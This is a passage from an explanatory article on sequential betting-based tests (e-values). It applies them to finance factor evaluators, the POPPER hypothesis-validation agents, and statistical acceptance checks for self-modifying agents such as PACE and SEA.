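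First, the evaluator tests factors over a different horizon from the one at which they are profitable. Momentum factors hardly predict the next day's returns, with an average correlation of 0.001, but the correlation rises to 0.009 by the 63rd day, and they earn money if an investor holds the shares for a month or more. Across five runs that began in 2016, the untested portfolios held 892 momentum factors, while the frozen evaluator admitted six. Short-term reversal, by contrast, has a strong daily correlation and passes the test quickly, but trading costs consume most of the return.

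The second reason is the delay caused by waiting for proof. The untested portfolio was invested within its first year, while the frozen evaluator's was still empty. In the nine-family search, the value, quality and growth factors stopped working in 2020, and almost all of the frozen evaluator's holding periods fell mainly after that.

A further experiment suggests that the delay is only part of the explanation. Qu and colleagues replaced the frozen evaluator with the patient one, which tests each factor once after 500 days. On the same submissions from the script, the patient evaluator's portfolios had Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for the frozen one. Its average wait was almost the same (500 days, compared with 510), so the improvement must have come from which factors it admitted. It admitted fewer reversal factors (72 per campaign instead of 87) and about five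 momentum factors instead of almost none. The betting rule admits the factor with the strongest daily signal first, regardless of trading costs. A single test after 500 days removes that advantage, and its lower threshold admits some factors with weaker daily signals.

An investor in this market would therefore have done better with the patient evaluator, even though it made a few more false admissions. Its other disadvantages are that someone has to choose the 500 days in advance and that it can't admit strong factors early. Qu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should test returns over the period the investor will hold the shares. The comparison is fairly weak evidence, because they designed the portfolio rules after first looking at the same data, and the frozen evaluator's portfolios never had a statistically significant excess return.

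### Testing scientific hypotheses

The same kind of bet can combine different experiments on one hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that does this with language models. Given a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", one agent proposes a measurable consequence, a second model checks that it follows from the hypothesis, and another agent writes the code to test it. The first agent sees the names of the available tables and columns but none of the data, so an unopened table can stand in for future data.

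Each test produces a p-value *p*, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no effect. POPPER converts it to an e-value with the formula *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. For ZAP70, the first test found no evidence of an effect (*p* = 1) and reduced the product to 0.5. The second had a *p* of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. After four rounds the product was 30.8, above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate.

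Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positives on data with shuffled columns. At a nominal rate of 10%, the false positive rates on three sets of hypotheses were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. POPPER confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. When they combined the p-values with Fisher's method, an older technique that assumes independent tests and no early stopping, the false positive rates were 17% to 31%.

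The formula can't protect against a bad test. Without the relevance check, the error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8% to 34%. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the full system, the rate was 78%. The most common failure was a misread p-value. The guarantee also holds only if the models' training was independent of the data. Many of POPPER's biological tables are public, so a model may have read about the results, and shuffling the columns can't expose such a leak.

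### Agents that modify themselves

Two systems apply such tests to changes that an agent makes to itself. PACE, by ZayxShawn, compares the old and new prompts on the same problems and ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining problem, the capital grows by half if the new prompt wins and falls by half if the old one does. PACE accepts the new prompt once the capital reaches 20, which takes wins on at least eight of the 40 practice problems.

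In runs where no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly, accepting any higher score led to 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless. PACE accepted fewer than one per run. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations in the runs with one large improvement, because it could stop early. However, PACE missed some real gains. When the available improvement was smaller, at 18 points, it gained 14 on average.

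The 5% limit in PACE applies to each change separately, so 100 useless changes could produce up to five false acceptances. The limit is also valid only for problems that played no part in choosing the change, but PACE reuses the same 40. ZayxShawn argues that an agent rarely has a supply of fresh labelled problems.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, aims for the stronger guarantee that an agent will probably never accept a bad change, however many it tries. The system, SEA, divides one error budget over an unlimited series of changes, giving the *k*-th a share proportional to 1/(*k* ln²(*k* + 1)). If the total is 5%, the first change is tested at the 3.1% level, the second at 0.6% and the tenth at 0.03%. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent's changes also alter the data it generates.

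In practice, this test was too slow and too strict. One round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta switched it off in the main experiments. When it ran alone, it accepted no changes. That run solved 36 of 52 programming problems, while a control run with the same effective setup solved 29. The seven-problem difference can only be noise, and it is larger than the five-problem gain Sengupta reports for the full system on the same model. SEA is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of strict control than of its benefits.

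### When new data are expensive

Testing a proposal requires outcomes that the proposer couldn't have known, but it doesn't require waiting for future events. For a program, the operator can draw new test inputs at random after each submission, often within minutes. In science, the evaluator can use existing data that the proposer hasn't opened, as POPPER does. If the proposer is a language model, unpublished records are safer than well-known public ones, which it may have seen in training. Each data table can provide a fresh test only once for a given line of research, and a second table on the same patients may share the first one's chance patterns.

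If every real test is demanding to run, less demanding ones can guide the search. SEA's coding agent writes its own tests from the description of a bug and keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired program. It can run them as often as it likes, while the official tests score only the finished repair. The agent's tests are sometimes wrong, which wastes effort but doesn't bias the final score. A laboratory could likewise search with simulations and run physical experiments only on the most promising candidates.

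A laboratory may also need fewer experiments than the waits in finance suggest, because the wait depends on the number of observations, not the number of days. With the best stake, the expected number of observations needed to reach the bar is about ln(bar) × 2σ²/μ². A factor with an edge of 0.03 has an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation per day. If a laboratory effect is half a standard deviation per measurement, one hypothesis tested alone needs about 24 measurements. The first admission would need about 85 with 2,000 places reserved and about 48 with 20. A laboratory can therefore reduce the number of measurements by nearly half if it screens its ideas before it starts to bet.
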